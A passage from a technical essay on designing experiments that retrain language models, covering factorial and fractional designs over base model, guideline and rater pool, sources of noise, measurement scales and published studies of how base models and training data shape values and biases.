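In these four cells, the three signs always multiply to +1. Guideline and pool therefore have matching signs (1 with X, or 2 with Y) in the two cells with base model B, and opposite signs in the two with base model A. Comparing B with A is the same calculation as measuring the interaction between guideline and pool, so the result is the sum of both effects (19.5 − 3.5 = 16). The guideline's estimate likewise includes the interaction between base model and pool (1.5 + 4.5 = 6), and the pool's estimate includes the interaction between base model and guideline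 (6.5 − 6.5 = 0). Statisticians call effects aliased when a design cannot separate them. Chen proves that, in general, a fraction of this type estimates the target effect plus or minus all the effects aliased with it. Repeating the four runs with new seeds would estimate these sums more precisely but would not separate the effects within them.

Using only half the runs can distort one factor's estimated effect much more than another's, as data in *Process Improvement*, an engineering handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, show. In an example with three factors and eight runs, the first factor's effect is 8.5 from all eight runs and 8 from four of them. The second factor's effect is 1.5 from all eight but 16 from the same four.

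Training the other four models separates the effects again:

| Main effect | B1X, A2X, A1Y, B2Y | A1X, A2Y, B1Y, B2X | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16 | 23 | 19.5 |
| Guideline | 6 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Rater pool | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |

In the second half the signs multiply to −1, so each interaction enters the estimate with the opposite sign. Averaging the estimates from the two halves therefore cancels the interaction, and half their difference gives its value. For guideline and pool, the interaction is (16 − 23)/2 = −3.5.

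Months may pass between the two halves, and raters recruited later may differ from the earlier ones. If this raised all four scores in the second half by 3 points, the estimates in the table would stay the same, because a constant cancels out of every difference within a half. Only the three-way interaction would be wrong, since it is the difference between the two halves' overall averages. NIST recommends splitting runs this way when an experiment must use two batches of material. A developer who plans to train all eight models but can't label all the data at once should do the same.

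### When a fraction is defensible

Statisticians grade these designs by resolution. At resolution III, main effects are aliased with two-way interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are not aliased with two-way interactions, but two-way interactions are aliased with each other. At resolution V, main effects and two-way interactions are not aliased with each other or among themselves, and two-way interactions are aliased only with interactions of three or more factors. A design's resolution is the number of factors in the shortest product of signs that stays constant across the chosen cells. In the four-model design, that product contains base model, guideline and pool, so the resolution is III, the highest possible for half of a three-factor design.

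The usual argument for running only a fraction of the conditions is that interactions tend to be smaller the more factors they involve. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, the protocol for a trial of an HIV care programme with five components, relies on this to choose 16 of the 32 possible conditions. In that trial, main effects are aliased only with four-way interactions, and two-way interactions only with three-way ones. The investigators had no theoretical reason to expect the three-way or four-way interactions to be large.

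Sengupta used a design of the same form to train language models with about 51 million active parameters, testing 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes and training each combination twice. The study measured the models' loss in predicting text, not their values. The largest main effect was 0.098 and the largest two-way interaction was 0.012, so on this measure the gains mostly added up. But one change, an extra gate in the attention layers, improved the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model and made essentially no difference on average across the 16 combinations. The best model had all five changes, but Sengupta could not tell whether it would be better without the gate, because that combination was not among the 16 tested.

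This reasoning applies poorly to base models, guidelines and raters. Running only half of a three-factor design relies on the two-way interactions being negligible, and there is good reason to expect interactions here. Guidelines can limit raters' discretion, for example, and a base model may rarely write the responses some raters would prefer. NIST recommends the full design when interactions may be large. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, the manual for a widely used design program, warns that resolution III designs, such as this one, "offer no protection against interactions".

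If both base models learn from shared responses, running half the design also saves only four training runs. The four cells B1X, A2X, A1Y and B2Y contain every combination of guideline and pool, so the developer still has to pay for all the labelling. Chen shows that putting more units in fewer cells does not in itself reduce the variance of an estimate. For example, a developer could train eight models as four cells with two seeds each or as eight cells with one seed each. Every main effect compares four models with four others either way, but only the eight-cell plan removes the aliasing. Half a design makes sense for these three factors mainly when the developer cannot train eight models, and then as a first stage.

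Running only a fraction of the cells becomes more attractive as factors are added. A fourth factor, such as identical versus tuned hyperparameters, raises the number of cells to 16, but a well-chosen eight give a resolution IV design. In that design, the main effects are not confounded with two-way interactions, but the interaction between guideline and rater pool cannot be separated from the one between base model and hyperparameter choice. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports an experiment with this layout on four optional components of an AI coding agent. The best combination predicted from the main effects was not among the eight, so the researchers added it as an extra run. The same precaution is sensible for retraining, because an overlooked interaction could make a combination chosen by adding up main effects perform worse than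 predicted.

### Changing one factor at a time

The most common alternative is to start from a reference model and switch each factor on its own. Starting from A1X, this also takes four models, which are A1X, B1X, A2X and A1Y. The last three are also in the fraction, which has B2Y instead of A1X.

The single switches give 20 points for the base model, 10 for the guideline and 4 for the pool. These are correct conditional effects at A1X, but they can be poor estimates of main effects. The guideline's 10 points are 8.5 more than its main effect, because a conditional effect includes every interaction that involves the factor:

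$$1.5 - (-6.5) - (-3.5) + (-1.5) = 10.$$

The two four-model designs estimate main effects about equally badly here. The one-factor-at-a-time estimates are off by 0.5, 8.5 and 2.5 points, and the fractional design's by 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5. The fractional design has an advantage when training is noisy, because each of its estimates compares two models with two others instead of one with one. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009), a guide to choosing between such designs, recommends basing the choice partly on whether the research question concerns main effects or effects at a particular setting of the other factors.

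Neither four-model design can reveal an interaction between factors, but combining the two designs can, and this requires one more model. With all five models, the developer can see that B2Y scores eight points lower than expected from the effects of switching each factor alone. The gap does not show which factors are responsible, but it is a good reason to train the remaining three models.

Work on language-model values often varies one thing at a time. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes four fine-tuning experiments, which vary the raters' demographics, the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the training algorithm in turn. Separate experiments are a clear way to study each choice, but they don't measure whether the effect of the treatment of disagreement depends on who the raters are. It may well, because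 the treatment determines how much of the raters' disagreement reaches the model.

### More than two levels

Real experiments often have more than two options per factor. Three base models, two guidelines and three rater pools make 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 cells, and a fourth pool would add six more.

A factor with three levels doesn't have a single main effect. With rater pools X, Y and Z, the developer can compare Y with X and Z with X, and the difference between Y and Z follows from those two comparisons. The interaction between three base models and three pools consists of 2 × 2 = 4 independent numbers. With two sets of guidelines as well, the experiment produces 18 scores, which determine one overall average, 5 independent main-effect contrasts, 8 for the two-way interactions and 4 for the three-way interaction. Anyone who reports a single number for "the effect of the rater pool" therefore needs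 to explain what it compares.

Balanced fractions are also harder to find. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of such designs, notes that the number of runs in a regular fraction must be a power of the number of levels, which leaves no obvious choice when some factors have two levels and others three. This experiment has no balanced design smaller than the full 18 runs. The number of runs must be a multiple of 9 to include each of the nine pairings of base model and pool equally often, and a multiple of 6 to do the same for the six pairings of base model and guideline, and 18 is the smallest number that is both. *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* (Connor and Young, 1961) catalogues fractions that keep main effects and two-way interactions separate, but it is meant for experiments with more factors than this one.

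The remaining option is an unbalanced fraction, such as a D-optimal design, in which a computer picks the cells that estimate a stated list of effects as precisely as possible overall. If the developer assumes that the three-way interaction is zero, 14 numbers remain to be estimated, so at least 14 of the 18 models are still needed. The developer can therefore leave out at most four models, a modest saving, and could not test the assumption with the 14 runs that remain.

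Such plans are also vulnerable to missing runs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned a D-optimal design with 242 configurations. Rate limits and database problems cut this to 167, which covered only three of the four levels of one factor. The researchers could still estimate the main effects and two-way interactions for the levels they had run, but with less statistical power. In a retraining experiment, the cells most likely to go missing are those with a hard-to-recruit rater pool or a base model that trains unstably, so the gaps would tend to fall on particular levels. Training the cells in a random order at least prevents a budget that runs out early from removing one whole level.

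## Noise, measurement scale and the number of models to train

The scores in the invented table are exact, but a developer who repeated a real cell from recruitment to evaluation would get a somewhat different score each time. Several steps add to this variation, and averaging reduces a step's contribution only if the developer repeats that step. How many models to train, and on what data, therefore depends on which steps vary most.

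### Where the variation comes from

The seed of a training run fixes the order of the training examples and other random choices. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how much the seed affects a model's values. They trained three purely pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions, using the answers most Democrats or most Republicans give. Of the questions on which a model sided with either group, the score is the share on which it sided with the Democrats. Across three seeds, the typical standard deviation of this score ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the base model and the training method. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO gave 1.2 to 2.3 points, less than supervised fine-tuning alone. Itzhak and colleagues also found some variation between seeds in their models' cognitive biases.

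Safety scores can vary by a similar amount. In the most extreme result of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82.

Base models also vary with the random seed used in pretraining. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models pretrained with different seeds and found that the predictions of the smaller models diverged during training and did not converge again. Isolating the effect of a pretraining corpus would therefore take several pretraining runs per corpus.

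The raters are also a sample. Another 50 people recruited from pool Y in the same way would choose differently on some pairs, and a model trained on their choices would score differently.

Using a limited number of test prompts adds error to the evaluation. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 40 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and four times as many prompts would halve it. Comparisons between models are usually more precise when every model gets the same prompts, because a prompt that draws a particular answer from one model tends to draw it from the others. The last source of error is the measuring instrument, which includes the wording of the questions, the answer format and the person or software that classifies the responses.

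### Why extra seeds cannot replace fresh raters

Suppose the developer recruits $K$ independent samples of raters for each of the four combinations of guideline and pool. Each sample labels one preference dataset, and the developer trains both base models on every dataset with $S$ seeds, which makes $8KS$ models. (The base model's effect is therefore a controlled direct effect.) The score of one model is then

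$$V = \mu_{bgr} + d_{grk} + e_{bgrks},$$

where $\mu_{bgr}$ is the true average for the cell, $d$ is the error of dataset $k$, which comes from the raters who happened to label it, and $e$ is the error from the seed. The standard deviations of the two errors are $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$.

The pool's main effect compares two averages, each covering $2K$ datasets and $4KS$ models, so its variance is

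$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{2KS}.$$

Assume standard deviations of 3 points for datasets and 4 for seeds. The 4 lies within the range that Liu and colleagues observed, while the 3 is a guess that a developer would have to replace with the result of a pilot. With 24 models, the standard errors in points are as follows, with interactions in the halved form that the formula for factorial effects gives:

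| Effect | K = 1, S = 3 | K = 3, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Guideline | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Guideline and rater pool, interaction | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Base model | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Base model and rater pool, interaction | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pool's main effect in the invented table is 6.5 points, which is significantly different from zero at the usual 5 percent level if the standard error is 2.4 but not if it is 3.4. Adding seeds to the $K = 1$ design would reduce the standard error only a little, because the first term of the variance stays at 9 and so the standard error cannot fall below 3. Adding test prompts would reduce neither term of the variance.

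The $K = 1$ design is imprecise and, worse, makes it easy to underestimate the standard error. The three models in each cell share a dataset, so the spread among them reflects only the seeds. A developer who estimated the standard error from that spread would get 1.6 instead of the true 3.4, and if the two pools did not differ, a test at the 5 percent level would give a false positive about 35 percent of the time. No later analysis can fix this, because the experiment has only one sample of raters from each pool under each guideline and so does not directly measure how much two samples from the same pool differ. With $K = 3$, the developer can average all the models trained on each dataset and treat the 12 averages as the observations.

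Research on evaluation has reached the same conclusion about AI judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) divides the variance from each source by the number of times the design samples that source. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judging model accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5 percent. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the original cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that extra test items do not reduce the error from a judge's tendency to favour particular systems, which only more judges can average out.

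Repeating runs can likewise reduce the variance only up to a limit. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that repeated runs on the same problem have in common. Repetition can't remove that share, so even endless repetition would remove only 5 to 41 percent of the variance.

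### What the extra raters cost

If each dataset stays the same size, going from $K = 1$ to $K = 3$ triples the labelling. With 10,000 comparisons per dataset, the total rises from 40,000 to 120,000.

Splitting each existing dataset into three avoids the expense, but smaller datasets may change a model less, which alters the effect under study. And if the dataset error comes entirely from who does the rating, dividing 90 raters into three groups of 30 triples the variance of each group's error, which cancels the benefit of averaging over three groups. The split does still make the error measurable. A cheaper way to lower $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is to spread the same number of judgements over more people, which requires no additional labels.

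The best number of seeds follows from the prices. If a dataset costs $c_{\text{data}}$ and a training run costs $c_{\text{run}}$, the variance of the pool's effect for a given budget is smallest near

$$S = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}{2\,\sigma_{\text{data}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{data}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}.$$

With the assumed standard deviations, one seed is enough when a dataset costs about as much as a training run, and two seeds are best when it costs nine times as much. Any money left over should go to new samples of raters.

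The base model's standard error of 1.6 rests on the assumption that a dataset's error shifts both base models by the same amount, so that it cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. This would fail if, for example, base model A barely responded to data that moved B a long way. Suppose each dataset also has a separate error for each base model, with a standard deviation of 2 points. This adds $2^2/(2K)$ to the variance, and the base model's standard error becomes 2.2 at $K = 1$ and 1.8 at $K = 3$. If each base model writes its own responses and different raters judge them, nothing cancels, and the standard error at $K = 1$ rises to 2.7. (The pool's standard error falls to 2.7 in that case, because the experiment now has twice as many samples of raters.)

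### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction can also appear or vanish depending on the scale the developer uses for the score. The log-odds of a proportion $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and have no upper or lower limit. Suppose a model starts at −2 in log-odds, and switching the base model and switching the rater pool each add 1.5, whether or not the other is switched. The two factors then don't interact in log-odds, but they do in proportions. The score rises from 12% to 38% with either switch and to 73% with both, whereas adding the two separate effects would give 64%.

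| Switches made | Log-odds | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 12 |
| Either one | −0.5 | 38 |
| Both | 1 | 73 |

Each switch alone adds 26 points, so adding the two gains predicts 64 percent. The actual figure is 73 percent, an interaction of more than 9 points even though the factors are additive on the log-odds scale. If the same model started at log-odds of −0.5, each switch alone would take it from 38 to 73 percent, and both together would take it to 92 percent. Adding the gains would predict an impossible 108 percent, so the interaction would be −16 points.

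Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists about this problem because they often measure the probability of a response. He argued that such results are interesting only to the extent that they reflect an underlying quantity, so researchers must specify how the probability depends on it. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction "removable" if a change of scale can eliminate it.

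The 12-point interaction between base model and pool under guideline 1 is removable, meaning that a change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order can eliminate it. Pool Y gives a higher score than pool X with both base models, and B scores higher than A with both pools. If the four scores (20, 24, 40 and 56) were renumbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, switching from pool X to pool Y would add 1 with either base model, so there would be no interaction. The interaction persists on the log-odds scale, where the same switch adds 0.23 with base model A and 0.65 with B.

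A reversal of sign, by contrast, appears on every scale that preserves order. With pool Y, guideline 2 raises base model A's score from 24 to 30 and lowers B's from 56 to 46. Geneticists face the same issue when they test whether a gene's effect depends on the environment, and *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* likewise finds that an effect whose sign flips between environments does so on any scale. Both factors need checking for reversals. In this example, only the guideline's effect changes sign, since B scores higher than A under either guideline.

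*Buy three but get only two* (2014) gives a quick test for any four cells. Of the two main effects and the interaction, the one smallest in magnitude is always ambiguous, meaning that its sign could change on another measurement scale. Under guideline 1, the base model's main effect is 26 points, the pool's is 10 and the halved interaction is 6, so the interaction is ambiguous. With pool Y, the base model's effect is 24, the guideline's is −2 and the interaction is −8, so the guideline's average effect is ambiguous, while the interaction holds on any scale.

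This test treats the four scores as exact. In the design with 24 models and $K = 3$, the guideline's effect for one base model and one pool has a standard error of 4.1 points, so the rise in score from 24 to 30 would not clearly differ from no change. Showing a reversal takes more data than showing an interaction, because the rise and the fall must each be distinguishable from noise.

The right scale depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how often users will meet a certain kind of response should use percentages, and then the 9 extra points matter however they arise. A claim about how training works, such as that raters amplify a base model's leanings, needs a scale with some justification. Log-odds have some justification because, in the idealised formula for preference training, the reward adds to a response's log-probability. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment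 via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar additivity for datasets used one after another.

Converting an average percentage to log-odds does not fully restore additivity. Suppose half the test prompts start at log-odds of −4 and half at 0, and each switch adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every prompt. The log-odds of the average score rise by 0.84 with the first switch and by only 0.66 more with the second. Fitting a model to the individual prompts is better than transforming their average.

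### How stable value measurements are

Changing the base model or the raters may move a score by a few points, and so can changing the test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, and separately asked for either the option's number or its full text. These changes don't alter the questions' meaning, but they often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the populations of 15 countries on the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

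They also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. When they asked GPT-4o to compare countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it ranked some above others. With a five-point scale, it chose the neutral midpoint in every comparison.

Newer models show similar instability. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, with 30 versions of the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer on the acceptability of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the variation from rewording and repeated sampling exceeded the spread between models. This criterion is strict because it adds the two kinds of variation together and applies to a test run only once. Averaging over many versions of the prompt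 would reduce the noise.

Averaging over many questions reduces measurement noise. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models given the same question twice gave the same answer only 70.5 percent of the time, but averages over 35 repeated questions correlated at 0.915 between the two occasions. But that correlation was measured across 50 different models. Models retrained from one or two base models probably differ much less, so the same measurement error would obscure more of the differences between them.

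Noise also depends on the type of task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording the prompt changed scores on a values questionnaire by an average of 9.3 percent relative to their mean, but decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5 percent. This is a reason to use scenarios, though changes to the prompt can sometimes affect them more. When Khan and colleagues had models choose between job applicants' cover letters, some preferences shifted considerably if the models were asked to give reasons before the rating.

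An error that affects all eight cells equally would cancel out of every comparison between them. A test format that interacts with the training is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues trained their models to answer with option numbers. When they listed the options in reverse at test time, the effect of the training data on the score changed direction in most cases. Models trained on more Democratic answers now appeared more Republican, apparently because they had partly learned to prefer certain numbers. Rewording the question while keeping the numbers and their order had much less effect. An experimenter who used only the original format would have mistaken some of this preference for a political leaning, and adding seeds or questions in that format would only have made the mistake look more certain.

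### What to fix in advance

A value can be measured in many defensible ways, so a developer who chooses among them after seeing the results can find support for almost any conclusion. Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publicly recording the plan before the experiment. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend choosing the system prompts beforehand and reporting at least one alternative.

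The developer should specify in the plan which scale to use for judging interactions and how to count refusals. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion under every prompt. If one guideline makes a model refuse more often, leaving out refusals means scoring the cells on different questions.

The plan should also list the contrasts of interest. A 2 × 2 × 2 experiment yields seven effects, and if none were real, the chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5 percent level is about 30 percent. Naming one or two as primary reduces that risk, and the remaining effects can be tested in later experiments.

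The third item is the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest change that would alter a decision. Suppose it is 5 points for the rater pool. To detect an effect of that size four times out of five with the usual test, the standard error must be at most the effect divided by 2.8, or about 1.8 points. Under the assumed standard deviations, one or two samples of raters per combination are not enough, however many seeds are used. Three samples require 15 seeds, or 360 models. Six samples require only one seed, or 48 models, but the developer has to pay for 24 datasets instead of 12.

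## Experiments that cross base models with training data

Four published experiments train different starting models on the same data and compare the resulting values or biases. Two conclude that the starting model matters more than the data. A third concludes that the starting model's influence can survive a large amount of preference training. The fourth traces a model's values mainly to its instruction data. The experiments varied different things by different amounts, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

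### Pretrained models and instruction datasets

Itzhak and colleagues ran the cleanest of the four experiments, the two-by-two swap of pretrained models and instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. Two purely pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, served as the base models, and there was no preference training. The Tulu-2 dataset, part of OLMo's original recipe, consists of curated dialogues. Flan, part of T5's recipe, contains more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-turn format.

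The experiment measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement, related to values but distinct from them. For each bias, the model answered matched prompts with and without an element that tends to trigger it. In the anchoring test, for example, the model chose what share of a resource to allocate, and in one version it first had to say whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. Scores range from −1 to 1, and zero means the added element made no systematic difference.

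Each finished model then has a list of 32 scores, and Itzhak and colleagues asked whether these lists group better by pretrained model or by dataset. Their main measure was the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, its silhouette is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. Well-separated groups score near 1 and overlapping ones near 0. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014.

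All three numbers are low. Models with different pretrained models were on average 12 percent further apart than models with the same one, and models with different datasets were 4 percent further apart than models with the same dataset. When the researchers used some 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the gap narrowed, with 0.066 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.034 for grouping by dataset. The grouping by dataset also became significantly better than chance.

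They checked the result on six publicly available models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another dataset of chatbot conversations. Again, the models clustered better by pretrained model than by dataset.

### What the clusters leave out

Comparing two groupings shows which main effect is larger but does not estimate the interaction. For a single bias, let $B$ be the main effect of the pretrained model, $D$ that of the dataset and $I$ their interaction in its halved form. Ignoring noise, two models that share a pretrained model but not a dataset differ by $D+I$ or $D-I$, and two that share only a dataset differ by $B+I$ or $B-I$. The average squared differences are therefore

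$$D^2 + I^2 \quad\text{(same pretrained model)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2 + I^2 \quad\text{(same dataset)}.$$

The interaction adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out when we compare them. The pretrained model could come out ahead in this comparison even if the interaction were larger than either main effect. Detecting the interaction would take a third grouping that separates models trained on their own dataset from those trained on the other model's dataset.

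Itzhak and colleagues also published the scores for every seed, which makes it possible to calculate the interactions. Three of the 32 biases behave quite differently:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect, a change of answer when equivalent options are worded differently, depends almost entirely on the pretrained model, while loss aversion depends almost entirely on the dataset. For the halo effect, in which one good trait colours the whole judgement, training on Tulu-2 gives a higher score than training on Flan when the base model is OLMo, and a lower score when it is T5. This interaction is about 0.3, with a standard error of 0.07 from the variation between seeds. However, it was picked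 from 32 cases because it was striking, and noise alone would produce one at least this strong about 7 percent of the time.

Over all 32 biases, the pretrained model accounts for about 45 percent of the squared differences among the four combinations, the dataset for 30 percent and the interaction for 25 percent. Seed noise adds the same expected amount to each of these components. Subtracting it leaves roughly 55 percent for the pretrained model, just over a quarter for the dataset and just under a fifth for the interaction. These variance shares describe only these two models and two datasets, and they are rough because there were only three seeds. They support the ranking Itzhak and colleagues reported, but "mainly shaped by pretraining" is a strong description when the pretrained model's share is about twice the dataset's.

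The choice of biases contributes to that lead. Two of the 32, the certainty effect and belief bias, are in the set because OLMo and T5 were already known to differ on them after tuning. Without those two biases, the pretrained model's share falls from about 55 to 46 percent.

Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned their models more lightly than the originals. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The published Flan-T5 scores 0.50 on belief bias and 0.90 on in-group bias, while their own Flan-tuned T5 models average 0.10 and 0.19. The experiment therefore probably understates the effect of the training data. The six public models were fully fine-tuned, which partly answers this objection, though their developers did not follow a common procedure.

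Bhatia and colleagues also crossed pretrained models with instruction data, and concluded that the data had a strong influence on the models' values. They used two models from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. In both families, training on WildChat shifted models toward neutrality on immigration, while training on Alpaca shifted them toward support.

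The datasets differ in the same way. Among examples related to the test topics, the researchers classified 72 percent of WildChat's as neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's as supportive. Most of WildChat's neutrality seems to come from refusals by GPT-3.5, the model that wrote its responses. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. A model trained on WildChat may therefore have learned to decline to discuss a topic rather than weigh both sides.

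### Instruction-tuned models and preference datasets

Murthy and colleagues crossed base models with training data at the preference-training stage. They studied the trade-off between telling the truth and sparing someone's feelings. In their test, a person has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is given the number of stars the expert would give the cake and picks one of eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

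To turn these choices into value scores, they fitted a model of polite speech from cognitive science. It assumes that a speaker chooses the reply $u$ by weighing three goals:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u;\phi).$$

The first term rewards conveying the true rating, and the second rewards making the listener feel good. The third rewards giving a certain impression, set by $\phi$. At $\phi = 1$ the speaker wants to seem purely informative, and at $\phi = 0$ purely kind. The researchers inferred the weights and $\phi$ that best explained each language model's replies.

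With both preference datasets and both algorithms, the instruction-tuned Qwen put more weight on information than the instruction-tuned Llama did, and less on the impression it gave. The datasets also had visible effects. UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset designed to reward truthfulness and instruction-following, led both base models to weight information more heavily than HH-RLHF did. HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, led them to weight kindness more heavily. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The researchers conclude that the choice of base model "may have an outsized impact".

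One exception to that summary is an interaction between base model and algorithm. The base model had a clear effect on $\phi$ under DPO but almost none under PPO. After PPO, all four combinations of base model and dataset ended with $\phi$ near 0.7. After DPO, Qwen was close to 1 with either dataset, while Llama remained more balanced. A plausible reason is that the PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM. Its training data also included parts of both datasets, which would make the datasets look more alike under PPO.

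Murthy and colleagues present these comparisons mostly as training curves, with few numbers, so it is hard to say how much larger the base model's effect was. Their error bars show variation across three wordings of the scenario, not across repeated training runs. They also note that one epoch of training may have been too little to reveal differences between the algorithms.

### How much preference data it takes to close a gap

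Christian and colleagues trained reward models, whose scores are used to train chatbots, to find out how long a difference between base models lasts when the preference data are the same. They first examined ten public reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma, using 54 prompts that asked for the best or worst thing in the world. On the prompts asking for the best thing, the Llama reward models leaned toward words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success") and the Gemma ones toward words about communion (relationships, such as "love"). The pretrained models differed in the same way.

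This difference was one of degree and medium-sized, with a standardised effect of about 0.4. Gemma's ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Llama's included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so communion words still outnumbered agency words.

Public reward models differ in training data as well as base model, so the controlled runs matter more. Besides the run with 77,000 comparisons, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap shrank as the amount grew, which in factorial terms is an interaction between base model and amount of data. They estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

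Some of this may instead be due to the length of training. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 16, so the smallest took about 1,600 steps and the largest about 13,000. In the run with 77,000 comparisons, the rankings took 3,000 to 4,000 steps to settle. The two smallest runs ended before or around that point, so their wide gaps could be due to too few steps, too few different comparisons or both. A run that repeated the 13,000 comparisons until it reached 13,000 steps would help separate the two explanations.

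The threshold of 100,000 comparisons may not be general. A pair of public reward models, also built from Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000. Their developers had added a term to the training objective that preserves the model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its original leanings. But these models were also trained on different data from the controlled runs, so the effect of the added term cannot be isolated.

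The other exception is Qwen. A reward model built from instruction-tuned Qwen favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from Llama's after training on 106,000 comparisons. The gap seemed to widen in the run with 77,000 comparisons.

These results come from one training run per condition and from one-word answers, and the training curves use a single prompt. A quirk of that prompt is unlikely to explain the Llama–Gemma difference, because Christian and colleagues found the difference across 54 prompts before any reward training. The size of the remaining gap and the point at which it closes are much less certain.

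### Preference data that take sides

In these preference experiments, no dataset consistently rewarded one side of the value in question. Murthy and colleagues used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two popular datasets in which Bhatia and colleagues found little difference in stance between preferred and rejected responses. Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs do reward one side. A large Qwen model wrote both responses to each of 9,453 prompts. The versions with original and reversed labels contain the same text, so any difference between models trained on them comes from the labels.

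The table below shows how much two models' stances after DPO changed when the labels were switched from favouring opposition to favouring support. Both models had already been trained on WildChat. Each entry is the difference between two published shifts, on a scale where 1 would mean going from never taking the stance to always taking it.

| Effect of the labels | Llama 3B, immigration | Qwen 4B, immigration | Llama 3B, climate action | Qwen 4B, climate action |
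|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in support | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Decrease in opposition | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Sum of the two | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 0.87 |

These are very large effects for preference data, and they differ between the models. On climate action, the labels moved Llama more than Qwen by either measure. On immigration, they had a larger effect on Qwen's support but on Llama's opposition, and about the same effect on both models when the two changes are added. Which model responds more to the data on immigration thus depends on how values are scored. After training toward opposition, Qwen's support fell by 0.24 and its opposition rose by 0.16, while Llama's support fell by 0.06 and its opposition rose by 0.46, mostly in place of neutral responses.

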